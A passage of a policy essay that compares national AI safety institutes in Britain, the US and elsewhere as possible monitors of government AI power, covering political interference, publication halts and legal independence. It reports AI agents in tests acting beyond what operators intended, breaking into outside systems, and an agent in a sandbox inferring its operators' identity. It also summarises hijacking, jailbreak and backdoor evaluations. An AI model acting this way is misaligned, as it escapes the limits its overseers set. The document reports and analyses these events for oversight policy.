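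MPs have had some trouble arranging to meet the institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade, asked in July 2026 for a meeting to help with an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute took almost two months to respond, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne complained to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way, and he sent Narayan a copy. This may just have been bad scheduling during a busy summer. The institute did appear on 13 October, alongside senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

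### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent the prime minister a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. The letter is a useful test of how frank they can be in public.

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the main warning from the institute's heads, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and they warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. This last warning is frank, because it implies that the institute's own tests might not give the government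 much notice.

Some of the letter's evidence concerned hacking. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The institute had published a similar finding in May, so this part of the letter told the public little new. The directors' overall judgement of where AI development was heading mattered more.

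Burnham appeared the next day before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He read out two passages from the letter and promised to publish all of it that afternoon. Between the passages, he said the prospect of AI building better AI without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributes those words to the letter. In the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), they come after the quotation ends, as Burnham's own comment, and the same is true in the transcript posted by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

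The mistake is small, but Burnham sounded more confident than the directors. In the passage he had just read, they called it highly uncertain how far the process would go. Readers could check this against the letter, which the Prime Minister's Office put online at 3.24 p.m., ten minutes after its own press release, on a page that names the AI Security Institute (2026) as the sender. The institute also posted it that day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

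The directors deserve some credit for publicly warning about what AI companies were doing, because it could have made relations with them worse. Their institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the Financial Times had reported in September that Anthropic withheld its latest one.

But the prime minister wanted to give the same warning. Burnham had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. On the Saturday before the hearing he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. By Monday his office had a press release ready, with four principles and a name for the agreement he wanted, the "Manchester Compact". He had probably planned the announcement before the letter arrived, though that doesn't mean anyone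 told the directors what to write. Burnham told Byrne that some people at the AI companies were also worried about the pace of development and thought governments needed to intervene.

The letter therefore shows that the institute can voice alarm about companies when the prime minister shares that alarm. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a letter he disliked, because the directors addressed this one to him and published it at his request.

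Burnham's four principles also deal with developers and barely cover governments. He wants people to stay in control of AI, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check their work, and AI to be a force for good. He told the committee that the last principle means developers should consider how "we concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". His aim, to keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it, is reasonable. But a monitor would need to ask who decides which actors are good, and what happens if a government always counts itself among them.

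### Has the institute reported on the government's own use of AI?

The closest known case is the institute's report on an accident of its own. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute did things their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. When staff detected the problem, they stopped all relevant work, investigated and published the results. The institute is now restricting internet access in its tests and monitoring them in real time.

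The institute had admitted to a less serious failure in April. Researchers placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what software can reach or learn. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

A monitor would need this willingness to publish bad news about itself. But both reports describe failures in a laboratory, and neither examines how officials use AI on citizens. The institute could publish the reports without asking a ministry for its files or contradicting a minister's account of a policy.

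After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most state benefits, Burnham turned to the civil service to examine the state itself. The attack came in the last week of November 2026, and he believed the attackers had used AI. He asked the department to arrange an expert-led review of what went wrong, and the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, to review every ministry's cyber defences. In the same announcement, he offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. The institute may well help with the reviews, but he did not put it in charge of either.

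Parliament has also focused on companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the institute's lack of legal power to obtain models and weak protection for whistleblowers. None of the ten headings mentions the government's own use of AI, although the report has a separate chapter on digital rights. If the institute wanted to find out how many benefit decisions the Department for Work and Pensions had delegated to software, a minister would have to approve the project and the department would have to agree to give it access to the files.

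## Who directs the US center's work?

The US center is at least as exposed to political direction as the UK institute. It came out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as MeriTalk notes, so his successor could change its purpose without Congress. The Trump administration has since rewritten the center's task list, removed one director after four days and told the center to stop publishing its test results. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

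### The task list of June 2025

The center is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's second name on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The first tasks listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) are fairly ordinary work for NIST: writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helping companies write voluntary standards.

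The center's main technical job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A laboratory test can demonstrate that a model finds security flaws, but not that a head of government will use it to bypass reluctant officials. "Such as" leaves some room for other subjects, and a small office can reasonably limit itself to risks it can measure. But on a strict reading, AI-enabled concentration of power might not count as demonstrable until publishing the evidence would no longer do much good.

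Much of the list concerns foreign AI. The center is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign AI and assess international competition. It is also to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden features that change a model's behavior in response to a particular trigger. A secret loyalty could work in much the same way, so staff who learn to find Chinese backdoors would gain a skill that a monitor needs. But they have no instructions to look for backdoors that serve an American executive or official.

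Lutnick also made the center the US government's main point of contact for companies that want to test or research commercial AI. This saves them from dealing with half a dozen agencies, and a developer is more likely to hand over an unreleased model to an office it knows. But that relationship would make it awkward for the center to publish a report on how few people at the developer control its strongest system.

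Another task conflicts with monitoring more directly. The center is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. If the EU required developers to disclose who can use their most powerful internal models, the center might have to argue against the rule on behalf of the companies it tests, even though the data would help a monitor.

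The tasks on the list include designing and running evaluations with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but not examining how any of them uses AI. Lutnick could add that task in another press release, but he or a successor could remove it the same way.

### The AI Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House gave the center a political subject to measure. It told the center to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of advanced Chinese models, checking them for censorship and for alignment with the talking points of China's ruling party. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the instruction in a letter to Lutnick. The phrase "as appropriate" lets officials decide which evaluations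 to publish.

President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the same month. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts a model's answers. The order leaves the detailed guidance to the Office of Management and Budget and gives the center no task. So the center was to test Chinese models for political slant and publish the results, while federal purchasing officials would judge whether an American model was neutral enough to buy.

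That division matters for AI power concentration because the federal government is a large customer. A developer that wants its business has a reason to keep its models from giving answers that annoy the administration, and may do so without being asked. If officials applied the order faithfully, it would also rule out a model that flattered the president. But they would be judging neutrality on behalf of the president who issued the order, and no outside tester would check their judgement.

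### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the center published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the evaluation as a response to the Action Plan. The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that the center had built with universities and other federal agencies.

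| Test | Result for DeepSeek | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1 was its best model | The best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks |
| Cost of similar performance | Its best model cost more | One US model cost 35 percent less on average |
| Hijacking of AI agents | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | Average of the leading US models |
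| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests | 8 percent |
| Misleading Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | US reference models |

In the hijacking test, the center gave AI agents a job to do for a user, then exposed them to instructions meant to divert them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In the jailbreaking test, the center used a common technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The center also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

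The political test consisted of 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, as Ticong reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). The official figure of four times as many as the American models therefore fits the Chinese answers better than the English ones, where the rate was about double and users would rarely have seen such claims.

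Lutnick summed up the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in December 2025, gives more detailed scores, which show that this depends on the test and on the American model. On the cyber benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40.0. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2 and V3.1 scored 89.0. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, V3.1 scored 54.8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the American model most like DeepSeek's because people can download it too, scored 42.6.

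The marketing firm Winsome Marketing has also criticised the method, objecting in a blog post that the private benchmarks make the results hard to verify. This is true, although keeping the questions private also stops developers from training their models on them. The firm also complained that the center had not explained which narratives it tested or how it judged their accuracy. That is a fair criticism of the press release but probably not of the full report, which has a section on the method.

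The cost comparison used GPT-5 mini, a small model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). That choice makes sense if the aim is to find the cheapest way to get a given performance. In May 2026, however, the center reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* that this newer model was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also said that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance and had reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. The administration presumably did not welcome the finding on cost, so its publication is some evidence that the staff were free to report what they measured, at least until then.

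The political finding was convenient for Lutnick, but it was probably right about the direction of the bias. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the research institute CEIAS asked Chinese models about politics and human rights in other countries. DeepSeek switched to Communist Party messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics. That is a higher share than the center found, but the two studies used different questions, so the figures are not comparable.

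### Testing for American official positions

The center applied its measure of Communist Party narratives to American models in both September and December 2025. By December it had named the measure the "CCP alignment score" and was using a larger set of questions. The score is the average percentage of party talking points a model agrees with when asked about a subject. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The center describes a high score as censorship, which is slightly imprecise, because a model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre might repeat no talking points and so get a low score.

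None of these evaluations measures how often a model repeats misleading claims by the US government, and the Action Plan did not ask for that. Independent studies can have the same gap. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assessed 7,200 answers from a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model for Chinese state propaganda and hostility to the United States, but not for undue deference to the US government.

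Looking at China first is reasonable because its rules on AI content oblige developers to respect official positions, and no American law does the same. But the testers could easily adapt the measure to American models. They could collect claims by the president and his departments that official statistics or court findings contradict, ask the models open questions about them in several languages, and count how often each model repeats the claims. They could then run the test again after a developer had won a large federal contract. A clear rise would not prove that anyone had applied pressure, but it would give a monitor reason to investigate.

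The center has the staff and software for such a test, but someone would have to decide which official claims are misleading. When the center calls a statement from Beijing inaccurate, the commerce secretary issues a press release welcoming the finding. Its staff would be unlikely to get the same response if they called a White House statement inaccurate, and their director has no protection from dismissal.

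### Directors and decisions in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk a few weeks earlier. If Transformer's account is right, a dispute over military contracts influenced who could run a technical testing office.

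Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and advised the deputy commerce secretary. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website that described the center's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency to set up a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (cited in Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security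 push*, 2026).

There can be good reasons to keep such results secret. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was needed, but asked the White House on 26 June to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help the many researchers and companies outside government who test AI, and that the center had warned them about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models through its public reports. On 25 June, a House committee had advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

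The center also had little say in the government's biggest decisions about American models that summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall's office seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and he reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

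A monitor should examine episodes like this one. Officials used state power to take a company's most capable models off the market, then helped reopen access after negotiations the public could not follow. A monitor would want to know what technical evidence the officials had and who overruled whom. The center was well placed to know the technical evidence, but by then it could no longer freely publish its assessments.

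Fall resigned in July, after three months. A department official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting head. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ousting by the White House in another, and the public evidence does not settle which it was. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in early November.

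Members of Congress asked more questions in August. Five Democratic senators wanted to know the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, the Washington Examiner reported in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). On 13 August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors, the deletion of the testing agreements and the halt to published reports. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by 1 September.

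Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for documents on how the administration tests advanced models. It suspected that the testing framework could hide corruption and manipulation of AI, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal doesn't show that the suspicion was correct, but it means outsiders have to take the framework on trust, which a monitor is supposed to prevent.

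The center took its present name in the autumn, after Trump's order on the word "superintelligence". Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). By the end of September, NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*. The center's tasks did not change, but the renaming shows how quickly a standards agency can adopt the president's vocabulary.

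### How complete was the halt?

The center's political tests disappeared from its reports a month before the June order to stop publishing, so the order cannot explain the omission. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, covers cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It has no score for Communist Party narratives, although the Action Plan had asked for one and the December evaluation had included one. The center may have run short of time, or someone may have decided that the subject was no longer appropriate.

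The center did not stop publishing completely in June. In July, it and the UK institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST still lists the assessment among its news, so the administration allowed at least one report on a Chinese model, produced with an ally. The administration has not published the order or described its scope, so it is unclear whether the restriction applies mainly to American models, to work the center does alone, or to everything without special approval.

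This is a serious problem for a possible host, because the public learned of the restriction only from a newspaper's unnamed sources.

### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises an October report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. That would put the invitation in April, around the time Burns arrived and left, and before the testing agreements were deleted and the reports stopped.

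The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials who knew about the discussions told the AP that officials at the center had recently received the request to report informally to a White House office. The two asked to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The story does not name the office, though it was probably one of the two that Kratsios and Cairncross run. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

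Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements on issues like cybersecurity and bioweapons, or alter and mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Nobody has shown that an official changed a result. The known interventions concern who leads the center and what it may publish, and a government that controls both has little need to change results.

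Others think the center will gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The summer's events partly support this view, since the center tested an important model but other people decided what to do about it. The UK institute, whose vice-chair was until recently also the prime minister's adviser, has had more influence on its government. Transformer also notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none.

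The center needs money. It receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts this year's total nearer $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. Executive-branch officials decide who gets money from that fund, so the center depended on them, rather than directly on Congress, for about a third of its income this year. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

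The case for closer ties to the president is fairly strong for the center's present job. If the center discovers that a model can attack hospitals, it should be able to reach people who can act on that finding the same day. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. Technical experts with access to the president might do this better than an ignored unit in the Commerce Department.

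However, the officials would be badly placed to report on the president's own use of AI. Extra money from the White House would make this worse, because the White House could take it away. Moving the officials back to the Commerce Department would not make the center independent either, since the center was formally under Lutnick when Burns lost his job and when its reports stopped.

The informal arrangement also makes it harder to find out who is responsible. Budd sent his June letter about the halt in publication to Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House. Seven weeks later, Khanna wrote to Lutnick about the same halt. The administration has never said publicly which of the three men, if any, ordered it.

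## Does any institute have legal independence?

None of the national AI institutes compared here has legal protection from the ministers above it. An act of parliament provides for South Korea's institute but lets the science minister decide whether to run it. The bodies in Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have no founding act, so officials can easily rewrite their mandates, as Howard Lutnick did with the US center's.

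A founding act is only one part of legal independence, and a body can have one without the other protections in the table.

| Institute | Founding act | Removal of the head | Budget | Power to demand information | Legal right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No special protection | Part of a department's budget | None | None |
| US | None, though bills would create one | No special protection; the White House removed one director after four days | Up to $10 million for 2026, within NIST | None | None; officials halted reports in June 2026 |
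| South Korea | The AI Basic Act permits the minister to run it | No protection in the act | State funds, through a research institute | Held by the minister | None in the act |
| Japan | None of its own; its parent agency has one | Protection covers the head of the parent agency only | Through the parent agency | None | None |
| Canada | None | No special protection | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | None | None |

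South Korea's AI safety institute looks strongest on paper, but the science minister controls almost everything it would need as a monitor. The country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Article 12 names the institute and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate safety. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. But Article 12 says the minister "may" operate it, so a later minister could close it without the National Assembly repealing anything. The minister also holds the power to demand documents from AI companies, and the institute sees them only if the minister passes them on. The act also excludes AI used solely for national defence or security.

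Japan has no act for its AI safety institute, but it has put the institute at a slight distance from ministers. The institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation with its own statute. Japanese law lets a minister dismiss the head of such a corporation only on listed grounds, such as a breach of duty. The institute's own director does not have this protection, and several ministries sit on the council that steers the institute's work. A legislature could still copy this arrangement for a monitoring body and extend the protection to the person who signs its reports.

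### What British ministers have offered

In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the UK institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, restated the policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators and didn't mention the institute. In October a peer asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd also pointed to existing regulators. Neither minister said whether the government had such a plan, but presumably it didn't.

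According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), Labour had earlier committed in its 2024 manifesto to "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the planned law would also make the institute an arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run day to day. ControlAI, a campaign group, says that the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, also promised the institute a statutory role. The government has not introduced the law.

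The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used this power by October 2026. Using it might restrain companies, but it would not make the institute more independent of ministers, because they would write the regulations.

The British government announced new security measures on 12 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first inspectorate had four inspectors for thousands of mills. It is a good precedent, perhaps better than Narayan intended, because the 1833 act gave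 inspectors a legal right to enter mills, whereas the institute he praised in the same speech has no right of entry.

His measures mostly concern cyberattacks and accidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposes to "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, to protect services such as hospitals from AI that escapes human oversight. The government will also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the amendments as settled, though the government proposes only to explore them. In either version, the institute helps plan the response to incidents and its legal status stays the same. Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full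 range of potential interventions under consideration", so he has not ruled out a statute.

Two parliamentary committees want to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee the institute access to new models, or ensure that anyone acts when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's. It wants the government, "accountable to Parliament", to decide what risk is acceptable. That is sensible for deciding whether a company may release a model, but it would not help much if the risk came from the government, unless Parliament had its own source of evidence.

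The other committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, pays more attention to the state. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and finds that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the entire AI supply chain. If that body could investigate prisons and ministries as well as developers, it would be closer to a monitor than the institute is now, though much would still depend on who appointed its head.

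### Bills to write the US center into law

Members of both parties in Washington want to give the center a founding act. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The authorisation would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could appropriate less.

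Republican Todd Young introduced a similar Senate bill, S 3952, with Democrat Maria Cantwell as a co-sponsor. It would write the center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. By October Cantwell wanted stronger measures. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan for NIST to set standards for the most advanced models, with independent audits of compliance and continuous testing by government and outside groups. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including cases where a model unsafely improves itself. The framework has no legislative text yet, and an aide said later talks would settle how to enforce it.

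Several other plans compete with these. Senate majority leader John Thune is working on an AI bill without Cantwell. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a package that would put the center into law and also override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Combining the two could reduce support for the center, since some lawmakers may want a federal testing office but also want states to keep their laws. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee vote in late August, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

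The White House has shown less interest in binding rules. When it unveiled its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A law that established the center but kept its standards voluntary might still suit the administration, because it would leave the president in charge of the center.

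That is also the main limitation of these bills for a monitor. A founding act would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center simply by announcing it, and members of Congress could ask why the center had not carried out a task the law required. But unless the act also limited dismissal and required publication, the White House could again remove a director within days and stop the reports, as happened in 2026.

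### Powers over companies and protection from ministers

Most of these proposals would increase the state's power over AI companies, but few would give an institute more protection from the state. Campaigners and politicians often call both "independence", so the two are easy to confuse.

ControlAI proposes turning the UK institute into "an independent AI regulator" under the science department, with authority to enforce safety standards. It could be independent despite sitting under a department, since many British regulators have considerable freedom from the departments that sponsor them. But the powers ControlAI lists all apply to developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* considers a new regulator for the most advanced AI, and mentions that ministers might hold its powers until it is set up. A minister could then demand a company's safety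 records without having to provide their own to anyone outside government.

Giving an institute new powers to compel disclosure without protecting it from ministers could be worse for monitoring AI-enabled concentration of power than the present arrangement. A minister who could dismiss the institute's head would effectively control whatever it compelled companies to reveal, whereas at present a company that distrusts the government can refuse to share its records.

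Protecting the monitor from ministers would require different clauses. The law would have to give the monitor a duty to examine departments and a right to their records. The law could also set dates for reports, so that readers would notice a missing one, and make the head's dismissal depend on someone other than the minister. Britain already has a public body with most of these protections, though it examines government finances.

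### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for Britain's economy and public finances. George Osborne, then chancellor of the exchequer, set it up in 2010 because people suspected chancellors of choosing forecasts that flattered their budgets. Parliament established it in law with the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011.

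The act requires the OBR to report on whether the public finances are sustainable and to publish at least two forecasts a year. The OBR has "complete discretion" over how it does this, but must be objective, transparent and impartial. It has a right to see the government information it reasonably needs, and can ask officials to explain it. The chancellor chooses the chair, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee can veto the chair's appointment or dismissal. The weakest part of the design is that the Treasury still funds the OBR.

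These protections have let the OBR embarrass chancellors of both main parties. In October 2024 it reported that the Treasury had failed to tell it about some £9.5 billion of pressures on departmental spending before the Conservative budget that March. In November 2025 it published the dates and results of the forecasts it had given Labour's Rachel Reeves before her budget. They showed that by the end of October she was on course to meet her main borrowing target, but she spent the following weeks preparing the public for bad news.

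The £9.5 billion episode also shows how a right to information can fail. The OBR was entitled to information about the pressures, but it had to know what to ask for or rely on Treasury officials to volunteer it. A monitor of the state's use of AI would have this problem more often, since a department can describe a new surveillance programme as a software upgrade. It would need a way to check what departments told it, such as procurement data or confidential reports of concerns from staff.

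In September 2022, Liz Truss's government exposed a larger gap in the law. The chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had given him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it in time, but the law let him choose when to ask for one. Investors sold British government bonds, and the missing forecast was one reason they distrusted the plan. Parliament closed the gap in 2024 with another act, which lets the OBR produce a forecast if a government announces very large tax or spending measures without requesting one.

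People noticed the missing forecast because they expected one. A new monitor would not have that advantage for some years. Its first reports would matter partly because they would start a routine that a minister would later find awkward to break.

Protection against dismissal also has limits. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, took responsibility and resigned in December 2025 after the office accidentally published its forecast before Reeves had delivered her budget. Because he resigned, the committee had no dismissal to veto. That seems a reasonable outcome for a serious mistake, but a hostile minister could also use a real mistake to pressure a chair into resigning. A monitor that handled secret military records would be at greater risk of this than an office that handles forecasts.

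### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had less protection when it published figures the president disliked. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

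The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer in January 2024 for a four-year term, but the statute gives a commissioner four years "unless sooner removed" and does not limit the reasons for removal. A fixed term of this kind mainly helps an official stay in office when the presidency changes hands, and does little to protect one whom the president wants to remove.

The bureau's procedures continued to work after its commissioner was dismissed. Career staff collect and process the data by published methods, and the commissioner sees the monthly figures only once they are final. The bureau announces release dates well in advance. In September 2025, under an acting commissioner, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's figure to a loss. Staff had evidently not started skewing the figures in the president's favor, although the dismissal may affect later decisions in ways that nobody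 can detect from the figures.

Trump also had to act in public, after the figures were out, because traders and journalists were expecting the report at 8.30 on a Friday morning and would have noticed if it were cancelled. The US center had no fixed publication dates. Even a law requiring only an annual report on a set date would have made the order to stop publishing much harder to hide.

Employment figures are easier to protect in this way than findings about political power would be. Statisticians largely agree on how to count jobs, so an outsider can tell when someone changes the method for a bad reason. A monitor could get some of the same benefit by committing to its indicators before it knew the results. For example, it could publish the number of high-impact systems with no appeal process on the same date every year.

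### Can Congress protect a director from the president?

A law allowing the president to dismiss a director only for misconduct or neglect would be an unreliable safeguard against what happened to McEntarfer. The US Supreme Court struck down such a limit for an agency led by a single director in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), and a year later did the same for a housing finance agency with narrower powers in *Collins v. Yellen*. The same objection would probably apply to a monitor inside the executive branch with a single head.

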